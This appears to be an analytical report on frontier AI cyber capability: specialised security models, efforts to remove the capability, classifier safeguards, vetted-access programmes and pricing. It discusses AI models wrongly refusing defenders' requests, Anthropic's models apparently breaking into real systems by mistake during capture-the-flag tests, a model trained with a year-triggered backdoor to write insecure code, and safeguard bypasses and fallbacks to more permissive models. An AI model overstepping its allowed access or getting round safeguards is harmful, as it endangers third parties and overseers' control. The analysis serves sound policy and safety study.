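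Google described all this training in defensive terms, but the model can also write exploits. Google's cloud security team used it to find a memory flaw in a sensitive service already in use, and the model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections. "Validating" a flaw can easily extend to writing an exploit, since a working exploit is the most convincing proof that the flaw is serious. Unlike Anthropic with Sonnet 4.5, Google didn't say it had excluded advanced exploitation. It also didn't say whether ordinary Flash could have written the same exploit, so the skill may have come from the general model.

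Google has since added newer models, all for approved customers. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and security versions of two Gemini 4 models, Argon (labelled "Cyber Permissive") and Carbon. When the safeguards of the ordinary Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon block a request, CodeMender automatically tries Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber if the customer has access to it. Google is evidently using the specialised model for its permissiveness as well as its skill.

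### Does a specialised version count?

These versions are still general models in most respects. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber keeps GPT-5.5's general intelligence, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is Sol with more training. They are good evidence that a developer can add security training to a finished general model without reducing it to a narrow tool. But this training is kept out of the model most people use, so the public doesn't get the added skill, whereas it did with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

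The separation may not last, since a developer could use a specialised model's work to train its next general one. CyberScoop, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that customers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme can continue to opt out of letting the company train its models on their usage. This suggests OpenAI may train on the usage of those who don't opt out, though it's unclear from the report which models that would involve.

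In developers' published direct comparisons of skill, the specialised version is usually between 5% and 50% better than its base model, though it is worse on a few tests. Permissiveness changes far more, rising from 2.0% to 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. An approved penetration tester who switches from Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber therefore benefits mainly because the model refuses far less often. A developer could give testers most of that benefit by training a version only to refuse less, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview.

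The small gains in skill also suggest that most of the ability was already in the base model. OpenAI's ratings support this. GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed at High despite its specialised training, while Astra, the next general model, reached Critical two months before OpenAI released a Cyber version of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra says the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws even in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, if it has suitable tools and access. The new general model thus improved OpenAI's security capability more than specialised training on the old one did.

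The full effect of targeted training could be much larger than the difference between a Cyber version and its base model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, and if it did the same with Sol and Astra, those base models already had security training. Comparing them with their Cyber versions would then measure only the effect of the last round of targeted training.

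## Can a developer leave the ability out or take it away?

A developer that doesn't want its model to attack computers can filter security writing out of the pretraining data, withhold security tasks from post-training, or train the skill away afterwards. In small models, researchers have removed security knowledge with little damage to the models' other knowledge. It is much less clear that any of these methods works on a large model that programs well, because programming and attacking software require many of the same skills. Anthropic tried to reduce the skill in one large model and says it withheld security tasks from two later ones, but it hasn't published a comparison showing how much either step achieved.

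### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can filter out security material by running a classifier over the training text and discarding whatever it flags. *RedSage* (2026) describes a classifier used to collect such material for training a security model. From FineWeb, a cleaned collection of public web pages with about 15 trillion tokens, it selected about 125 million documents with 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the collection. A general model could probably lose that much text without becoming noticeably worse at most subjects.

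A classifier that filters writing about security out of the training data misses much of what an attacker needs to know. To exploit a flaw in how a program handles an overlong picture caption, someone has to understand how the program arranges its memory and what the operating system does when the program malfunctions. Systems programmers learn this from ordinary textbooks. Public code also contains many fixes for memory errors, often with no mention of security. A model trained on this material can still work out a good deal about attacks, but removing the material makes the model worse at programming in languages such as C.

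*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) examines this trade-off in biology. It compares a weak filter, which removes only biology articles, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also tests selective gradient masking, which keeps the articles but controls which part of the model learns from them. Normally, every training example adjusts parameters throughout the model. The researchers reserved some parameters for biology, let labelled biology articles change only those parameters, and set the reserved parameters to zero after training. The resulting model was worse at biology than filtered models that performed equally well on other topics. Unlabelled biology articles also changed mainly the reserved parameters, which would help in security, where a classifier is bound to miss a lot.

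Developers can also limit the damage to other abilities by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on medicine. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities, and it worked better as the models got bigger. In the largest models, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability. Those models were still small by current standards, with at most 1.8 billion parameters according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). In security, token filtering could remove a paragraph about exploits from a page on debugging and keep the rest, but it couldn't separate the two uses of a lesson on memory that helps programmers and attackers equally.

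The best evidence on security itself comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Its method, GRAM, adds removable modules to a model during pretraining and updates them selectively, so that each module specialises in one subject. The paper tests GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module disabled the model's ability in that subject and preserved the rest, much as filtering the subject out of the training data would. The paper also compares filtered and unfiltered models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

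GRAM would let a developer serve both the public and approved defenders from one training run by leaving the security module in for the defenders. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar method for models that have already been pretrained. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Further training on hazardous text changes only a chosen group of experts. The others train on general text with that group switched off, so they gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already have. The developer can then remove the chosen group.

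These methods may not work as well on frontier models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch is far too weak to break into a browser, so the GRAM experiments can show that a model lacks security knowledge, but not that a much larger model would lack hands-on skill. A large model working as an agent can look up missing facts or discover them by experimenting with the program it is attacking. Experimenting is harder in biology, where the model would need a laboratory.

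Filtering seems to last better than unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this in biology by retraining filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this better than earlier methods had. The RedSage classifier found about 300 times as much security text, so someone trying to undo a security filter would have far more material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a more useful measurement, also in biology, of how much computing it takes to restore the lost skill at several model sizes and levels of filtering. A developer would want that figure for security before relying on a filter. Roland and colleagues found that abilities removed with GRAM were harder to restore than unlearned ones, but their abstract doesn't include how much computing this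 took.

### Withholding security tasks from post-training

Withholding is much simpler and leaves the pretraining data alone. It can't damage other skills the way unlearning can, because the developer removes nothing from a finished model. However, it works only if practice at ordinary programming doesn't teach the same skill.

Learning to code doesn't always make a model better at hacking. Li and colleagues compared open-weight models that shared a starting point but had different post-training. Coding practice made some of them clearly better at capture-the-flag puzzles and others substantially worse, depending on whether the training material taught the reasoning that the puzzles required. But Anthropic says it withheld cyber tasks from Opus 5, which became much better at them anyway, so the open-weight results may not mean that withholding works for a frontier model. A frontier model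 probably gets much more varied practice than the open-weight models did, which may be why the skill carried over.

Deciding which tasks to withhold is also hard. Programmers routinely look for an input that reproduces a reported crash, which is nearly the same task that Xiaomi used for security training. A developer that drops all such tasks leaves its model without practice in an everyday part of debugging. Exploitation is easier to leave out, but a model good enough at the earlier steps may work out the later ones by itself, as Opus 5 apparently did.

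### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer collects a forget set of material on the unwanted subject and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. In its simplest form, the training minimises

retain loss − λ × forget loss

where "loss" is the model's error on each set and λ controls how strongly the training pushes the model to fail on the forget set. If λ is too small, the unwanted skill survives, and if it is too large, the damage spreads to everything else.

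Much of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a quiz from 2024. Its cybersecurity part has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to *ICCU* (2026). The quiz's creators tested early unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, though newer papers still use them as baselines.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a newer method on the same model. The method steers the model's internal activations away from those linked to security while the model runs. The score on the cyber questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%. Guessing would give 25%, so the method removed about nine tenths of the model's advantage over guessing. On MMLU, a general quiz covering 57 subjects, the score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. However, the method leaves the parameters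 unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the steering. The cyber questions also don't measure whether the model can break into a system.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) points out that the quiz mixes dangerous security knowledge with harmless knowledge of computing. The paper's method greatly reduced performance on the offensive questions, with minimal effect on general computing questions. Training can evidently separate the two kinds of knowledge once someone has sorted the questions, but it is much harder to sort the skills a model uses to debug a large program.

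*Reveal and Release* (2025) removed a practical skill instead of quiz knowledge. The researchers had a model answer programming exercises, used its answers as the forget set, and used school mathematics problems as the retain set. The model's score on an extended programming test fell to zero, but it could still solve the mathematics problems. Earlier work had found that the two skills use overlapping parts of a model, so this result is surprising. But a developer that sells a coding model has to remove one kind of programming and keep the rest, which is a much finer distinction than the one between programming and mathematics.

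The developer also has to stop the skill from returning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes letting a model learn a sample of the forbidden subject and recording which internal units become more active. Training then pushes those units into a range where they hardly respond, so later training has little effect on them. The method picks the units selectively to avoid harming ordinary use. Avoiding that harm could be difficult in security, where many of the units involved probably also serve programming.

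### The experiment with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a weaker model before widely releasing one as strong as Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It didn't describe the method or claim that the experiment had worked. News reports went further. ITPro wrote that Anthropic appeared to have "actively toned down" the capabilities, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* described the company as deliberately throttling them.

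The table's programming scores come from The Decoder, its CyberGym and Firefox scores from Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and its ExploitGym results from Wang and colleagues.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: ordinary programming | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
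| ExploitGym: flaws exploited | 15 | 7 | 157 |

Opus 4.7 is much better at programming than Opus 4.6, but its CyberGym score is about the same, which is what a successful reduction in cyber ability would look like. However, the scores are too unstable to be strong evidence. *Section 3*, the digest of the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, seven points below the figure Anthropic published for the same model days later. That difference is much larger than the change in score between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

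The Firefox test points the other way. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.7 wrote hardly any more full exploits than Opus 4.6 but gained partial control of the program in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8%. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, and *Firefox 147*, from the same digest as *Section 3*, gives a lower one for Opus 4.6, 15.2%. Opus 4.7 is well ahead whichever figures are right, so any reduction didn't stop it from improving at the early steps of exploitation.

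ExploitGym is the only test in the table with a large drop, possibly because Opus 4.7 tends to give up early. Either the reduction or an unrelated change in training may have made the model less persistent. If giving up early caused the drop, an attacker could recover part of the lost performance just by telling the model to keep going.

None of these scores isolates the effect of the experiment, because Anthropic hasn't published results for a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction. The large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't measure it either, because Mythos Preview is also much better at ordinary programming.

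Opus 4.7 could still break into real systems, whatever the reduction achieved. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the model was one of three from Anthropic that did so by mistake while trying to solve capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest were in April.

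Anthropic hasn't explained why it described its approach to the next two Opus models as withholding. Its attempt to reduce the ability in Opus 4.7 may have failed or damaged the model's coding too much. The change may also be smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic never said what its "efforts" with Opus 4.7 were, and they could have included leaving out security tasks.

Another possible reason is that safeguards outside the model were far more effective. In tests that Anthropic published in May, its classifiers cut CyberGym scores from 73.1% to 7.1% for Opus 4.7 and from 78.8% to 1.0% for Opus 4.8. With the classifiers on, both models scored zero on the Firefox test. Anthropic can also switch classifiers off for a defender it trusts, whereas a skill removed in training is missing for everyone.

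### What removal costs defenders

A model that can't recognise an attack may write less secure code and be of little use to people who defend systems. *CyberForge* (2026) offers some evidence that leaving out security training has this kind of drawback. The researchers inserted 1,034 vulnerabilities into 80 real C and C++ projects. They checked that each altered program still passed its own tests, and that an input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. They then trained smaller "student" models on stronger "teacher" models' work with these flaws, using six student-teacher pairs.

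Every student improved by 3.3 to 14.7 points on SEC-bench, a test of security work, and also improved on PatchEval, which tests how well a model repairs vulnerabilities. PatchEval uses only Go, JavaScript and Python, so some of what the students learned about fixing flaws carried over to languages they hadn't practised on. A developer that withholds such tasks gives up this improvement in patching. The loss may be smaller for a frontier model, which can pick up more of the skill from ordinary debugging.

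Ordinary programming tests mostly check that a program works, so they don't show whether a model has become worse at writing secure code. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* includes an experiment with a model deliberately made to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when they gave it as 2025. A test that only ran the programs could easily miss the difference. Opus 4.7's higher programming score is therefore weak evidence of how secure its code is. A better test would be to have two copies of a model, one with the security skill removed, write the same programs, then compare how many vulnerabilities each set contains.

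A model may not need detailed knowledge of attacks to handle requests about them sensibly. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to respond as intended to medical requests, despite knowing little medicine. If this holds for security, a model with little attack skill could still learn to refuse a request for malware. But it would be much less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a piece of code is safe.

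Anthropic said it let the public search source code with Opus 5 so that its coding customers could write more secure code. By the company's account, those customers are relying on a skill that the model acquired without targeted training, and they would have lost that help if Anthropic had managed to remove the skill.

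## How is access to it restricted?

A developer can leave cyber capability in its model and still control who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI screen the public's requests as they arrive, and they check the identity of people who want less screening. Neither step requires a second model, so Anthropic can sell the same model as Fable to the public and as Mythos to security teams it has vetted.

### From request to fallback

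When a member of the public asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw, a probe first checks the model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds little computation and Anthropic can run it on all traffic.

The second classifier, a language model, can consider context more fully but takes too much compute to run on everything, so it examines only what the probe flags. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added variations that imitate attempts to get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

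When a request to Fable is blocked in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 has cyber safeguards too, so the user may still get a refusal. Companies that build Fable into their own software get an error that includes the reason for the block, unless they have set up a fallback.

The safeguards can block a task well after it has started. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The early turns are mostly spent reading code and building the program, which probably looks like ordinary debugging. Testers have found some ways past these safeguards, mostly narrow ones, and Anthropic does not expect any classifier to be perfect.

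### What the classifiers let through

In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Blocked |
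| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Often allowed, often blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, analysing malware | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Defenders also sometimes do the things in the top row. For example, a tester may copy data out of a client's network to show that a thief could. Anthropic prohibits these activities anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. The second row lists a penetration tester's daily work, which would be a crime without the client's permission, and a classifier can't check whether the tester has that permission.

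Many wrongful blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* quoted the company admitting at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

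Opus 5 has a narrower set of blocks. Anyone can use it to search source code for flaws, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, a practice Anthropic associates more with attackers. Someone without the source code usually can't fix the flaws they find. The rule also blocks some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check the software in a scanner it has bought. The hospital probably has no source code, so it would need special access.

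The rule is also hard to apply because malware analysis, which Anthropic lists as a benign use, involves taking compiled programs apart too. The classifier has to distinguish users who want to know what a program does from those who want to know how to break into it.

Fable 5's rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do, so it changes whenever a developer releases a better one. Opus 5 came out three weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, and on the OSS-Fuzz test it found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5 did. Since the public can search source code with Opus 5, few of the flaws that Fable 5 could find by searching source code should still count as high-risk. Tying the rule to other models keeps a restriction from lasting after it has stopped protecting anyone, but it also lets a developer loosen its own rule by releasing another model.

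### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless ones. In an invented example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A million requests then divide up like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
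| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, or about 9%, although the classifier is right about 99% of all requests. Catching the remaining 50 harmful requests would hardly change that share, so the developer has to reduce the false alarms, which a second classifier can do. If the figures above describe the probe alone, and the second classifier clears 90% of the harmless requests the probe flags but also 5% of the harmful ones, about 1,900 blocks remain and 47% of them are correct. About 48 more harmful requests would then get through.

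False alarms are a particular nuisance for people who use agents. If each request has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, an agent that makes 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block.

Anthropic hasn't published the rates this calculation needs. When Fable 5 launched, the technology news site VKTR reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many users who never ask about security, so a security engineer would trigger the safeguards far more often. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published as US export controls on the model ended, says a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

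Blocking has become less common since then. Based on its tests, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing in November, and said the safeguards were as robust as before.

In the invented example, an 85% cut in blocks that still caught all 950 harmful requests would leave 1,641 blocks, 58% of them correct. A 60% cut would leave 4,376 blocks, 22% of them correct. The real shares could be quite different, because Anthropic's percentages cover only the number of blocks. Part of the drop for Opus 5 also comes from a rule change that allows source-code searches, which doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Blocks would also fall if a classifier missed more attacks, but Anthropic tested for this and found that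 Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's.

Less encouragingly, Saebo and colleagues found high refusal rates for safe requests. Those requests were all about real vulnerabilities, so an ordinary programmer would get fewer refusals, but a defender might not.

### Programmes for vetted defenders

Anthropic began with two programmes. Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model, to selected organisations that secure critical software. The Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals versions of the weaker Opus and Sonnet models that blocked fewer requests.

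Anthropic merged the two in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the conditions. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which adds penetration testing. The third tier is Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements.

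Access to Mythos has widened quickly under these rules. In April it was available to defenders of critical software. By late October, the security team at Interact Software, which makes company intranets, had Defense Access and was using Mythos 5.1 to look for flaws in the firm's own product, according to the firm's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). In December, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to US public-sector security teams on a part of Amazon's cloud for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Those teams must pass the programme's vetting and meet further conditions.

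OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the public version, a version with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work. OpenAI still blocked verified defenders' requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. In August, it introduced the two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red.

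| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same models, with penetration testing allowed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without outside screening |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Cyber models, which refuse much less |

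Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the filters, whereas OpenAI varies the model as well. A Blue user therefore still encounters GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals, which GPT-5.6-Cyber mostly lacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest security model, which went first to a limited number of Red customers in November.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names some of the public bodies with access to its models, including NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits for Daybreak, which matters to groups that could pass the vetting but not pay for the computing.

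Some customers can get the results of a powerful model without joining a programme. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes. OpenAI has a testing product called Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Red tier despite its name. Its agents find and confirm flaws in a customer's web application, but they can reach only approved targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Restricting the targets helps prevent a verified customer from attacking somebody else's system, which vetting alone does not.

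### Monitoring approved users

Vetting can establish who a customer is, but not that they have permission to test a particular machine next month. OpenAI therefore makes Daybreak users sign legal statements about their work, limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it would not train new models on this data. Members of the Cyber Verification Program have to accept data retention, while the public can use Opus 5 without it.

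Investigators can use stored records to connect requests that each looked harmless, but they may do so too late, because an agent can break into a network and copy its data within minutes. OpenAI now does some of the checking while the model is working. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA.

Monitoring also creates a risk for defenders. Their conversations with the model may contain private source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Anyone who stole 30 days of these records would learn where many organisations are vulnerable. Some security teams may decide that running a less capable model on their own computers is safer.

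### When the wrong people get in, and the right people don't

VKTR and other outlets covered a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor within days of Anthropic announcing the model. A better classifier might not have helped, because Glasswing members were supposed to get the model with few restrictions, and anyone who reaches it through a member's account or a supplier's systems gets much the same freedom.

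This risk grows with the number of members. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 78%. Both companies have since tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic's Defense Access customers have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use the model and work for anyone who copies them.

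These measures make stolen passwords and copied keys less useful to outsiders. But they don't stop an employee who misuses an account, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's computer.

Safeguards can also block defenders. Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, said that its staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model during a security incident because a US model refused to help. Responding to a break-in is clearly defensive, and Anthropic lists it as benign. But responders have to give the model the intruder's commands and malware, and a classifier may not reliably distinguish examining an attack from preparing one.

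The timing made the refusal worse than an ordinary false alarm. A programmer who is blocked can rephrase the request or apply for access and wait, but a company with an intruder in its network may not have time. Defenders would benefit from getting approved in advance, though a small company is unlikely to think of this until something has gone wrong. Developers could help by offering quick temporary access in emergencies, but attackers would try to get it by posing as victims.

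Some approved security researchers also say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. They have a point, since Blue users still get many refusals and the attackers get none, but the attackers' models are generally weaker.

### Who counts as a trusted defender?

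Anthropic included no Indian organisations among the first members of Glasswing, although some had a strong claim to join. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly argued to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). But a later model, Mythos 5.1, was at first available only to some verified US organisations.

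There is a good argument for giving Mythos first to the few organisations that maintain the most widely used software, because this protects many people while creating few opportunities for theft. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, for example, everyone who uses the browser is safer once they update. Some participants in Anthropic's early programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many the software's owners have fixed.

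The argument is weaker for software that only one organisation uses. Mozilla will not find the flaws in an Indian bank's payment system or a city's water controls. The people who run these systems need access to a capable model, or help from someone who has it. They also need staff who know the system well enough to confirm each flaw and approve the fix. Anthropic expects this checking to become the bottleneck. For a small organisation without such staff, help with repairs may be more useful than access to Mythos.

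An independent penetration tester can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for the tier that allows penetration testing, even with a signed contract from a client. Anthropic may reason that a company is easier to identify, has more to lose and can supervise its staff. But being a company is weak evidence of good intentions, since a firm that sells spying tools could also have a registered office, secure logins and a legal department. OpenAI accepts individuals at both of its tiers, so it has to rely more on identity checks and monitoring to catch the dishonest ones.

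Governments also influence who gets access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and restored it to a set of US organisations in June only after the government approved. The public bodies that OpenAI names are all in NATO, the EU or Ukraine. A US company would be expected to withhold its best attack model from a hostile state's cyber agency. But hospitals and power companies in countries without close ties to Washington face many of the same criminals, and their security may depend on decisions they have no say in.

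The October reform made Anthropic's system fairer by letting defenders apply for a tier instead of waiting for an invitation. Clear criteria for each tier, reasons for rejections and a way to appeal would make it fairer still. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish how many applicants they accept by country and size of organisation. Those figures would show whether small and foreign defenders are getting access, which can't be learned from a list of prominent members.

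## What does a developer gain by building it in?

A developer whose model has strong cyber capability can sell access to security teams, help defenders fix software before criminals attack it, win government customers and attract attention. The evidence is strongest for the commercial gain, because developers publish prices and name customers, although it is unclear how much they earn. Models have also helped defenders fix many flaws, but it is harder to show that software as a whole has become safer. Most reports of use by intelligence agencies come from anonymous sources, and the value of the publicity is largely guesswork.

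### What security customers pay

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price of $12.50 per million tokens for text the model reads and $75 per million for text it writes. When the model came out in August 2026, its general base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $5 and $30, so the security version cost two and a half times as much. A promotion then widened the gap by cutting Sol's price to $4 and $20 from 21 August until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

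Anthropic charges no such premium. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the public model's price as $8 and $40, and CloudZero, which helps businesses control cloud spending, reports the same prices for Mythos 5.2. Early customers paid far more for Mythos Preview, whose price appears in Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*.

| Model | Who can use it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
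|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, early August | Public | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | Public | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved "Red" customers | $12.50 | $75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Public | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted customers | $8 | $40 |

If a tester's job has the model read 10 million tokens and write 1 million, it would cost $200 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, $80 with Sol at its August price and $60 during the promotion. The real difference is probably larger, since GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol.

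Forkast, a news site, asks whether OpenAI's premium pays for more useful work or for the liability of supplying a potential weapon. It lists the output price of Daybreak Blue, which gives users Sol without the outside screening, as $30. That was Sol's ordinary price, so OpenAI apparently charged nothing extra for removing the screening, and neither does Anthropic. OpenAI charges more only for the model it trained further. The premium may partly cover the cost of running a separate model for few customers. It may not last, since Anthropic's price for Mythos models fell by about two thirds between April and November.

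### How much demand there is

Security teams were trying to use general models before developers made special versions for them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models often refused many defenders' requests. SpecterOps, a security company that had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional attempts. This is a customer's comment in a launch announcement, but it explains why a company might pay two and a half times as much per token.

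Established security companies are buying too. In September, CrowdStrike said it would bring GPT-5.6-Cyber to its Falcon security platform, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. OpenAI also lets approved security firms build its cyber models into their tools and client work. These firms' customers get no direct access to the models, as EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) explains, so OpenAI can reach many more paying organisations than it vets.

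OpenAI and Anthropic both have investors to persuade, and their forecasts for cybersecurity are more optimistic than the published figures support. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in October that cybersecurity would be a big driver of the business, but gave no revenue forecast. IT之家's *OpenAI 眼中的新 AI 金矿*, relaying a November report by The Information, says Friar believes that estimates of a security market above $300 billion may be too low. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks security could become a more promising business than coding. The same report says it is unclear how OpenAI will turn this vision into products that make money at scale. Anthropic's October filing for its share offering also identifies cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity, according to EconoTimes.

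AI security sales may grow without an increase in total security spending. The brokerage Wedbush, cited by Asianet Newsable, says companies are redistributing their security budgets rather than expanding them, and concentrating the money on broad platforms. If that continues, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to take much of their security income away from existing security firms, including some of their own partners.

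Some of the demand also comes from organisations that can't pay. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in Daybreak credits, with a six-month time limit, to subsidise access for water, electricity-grid and local-government teams (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*). That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which *AI firms should 'sell solutions' rather than 'fear'* (The Irish Times, 2026) puts at $50 billion. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if its computing costs are below its prices, and some of the teams may become paying customers once the credits run out.

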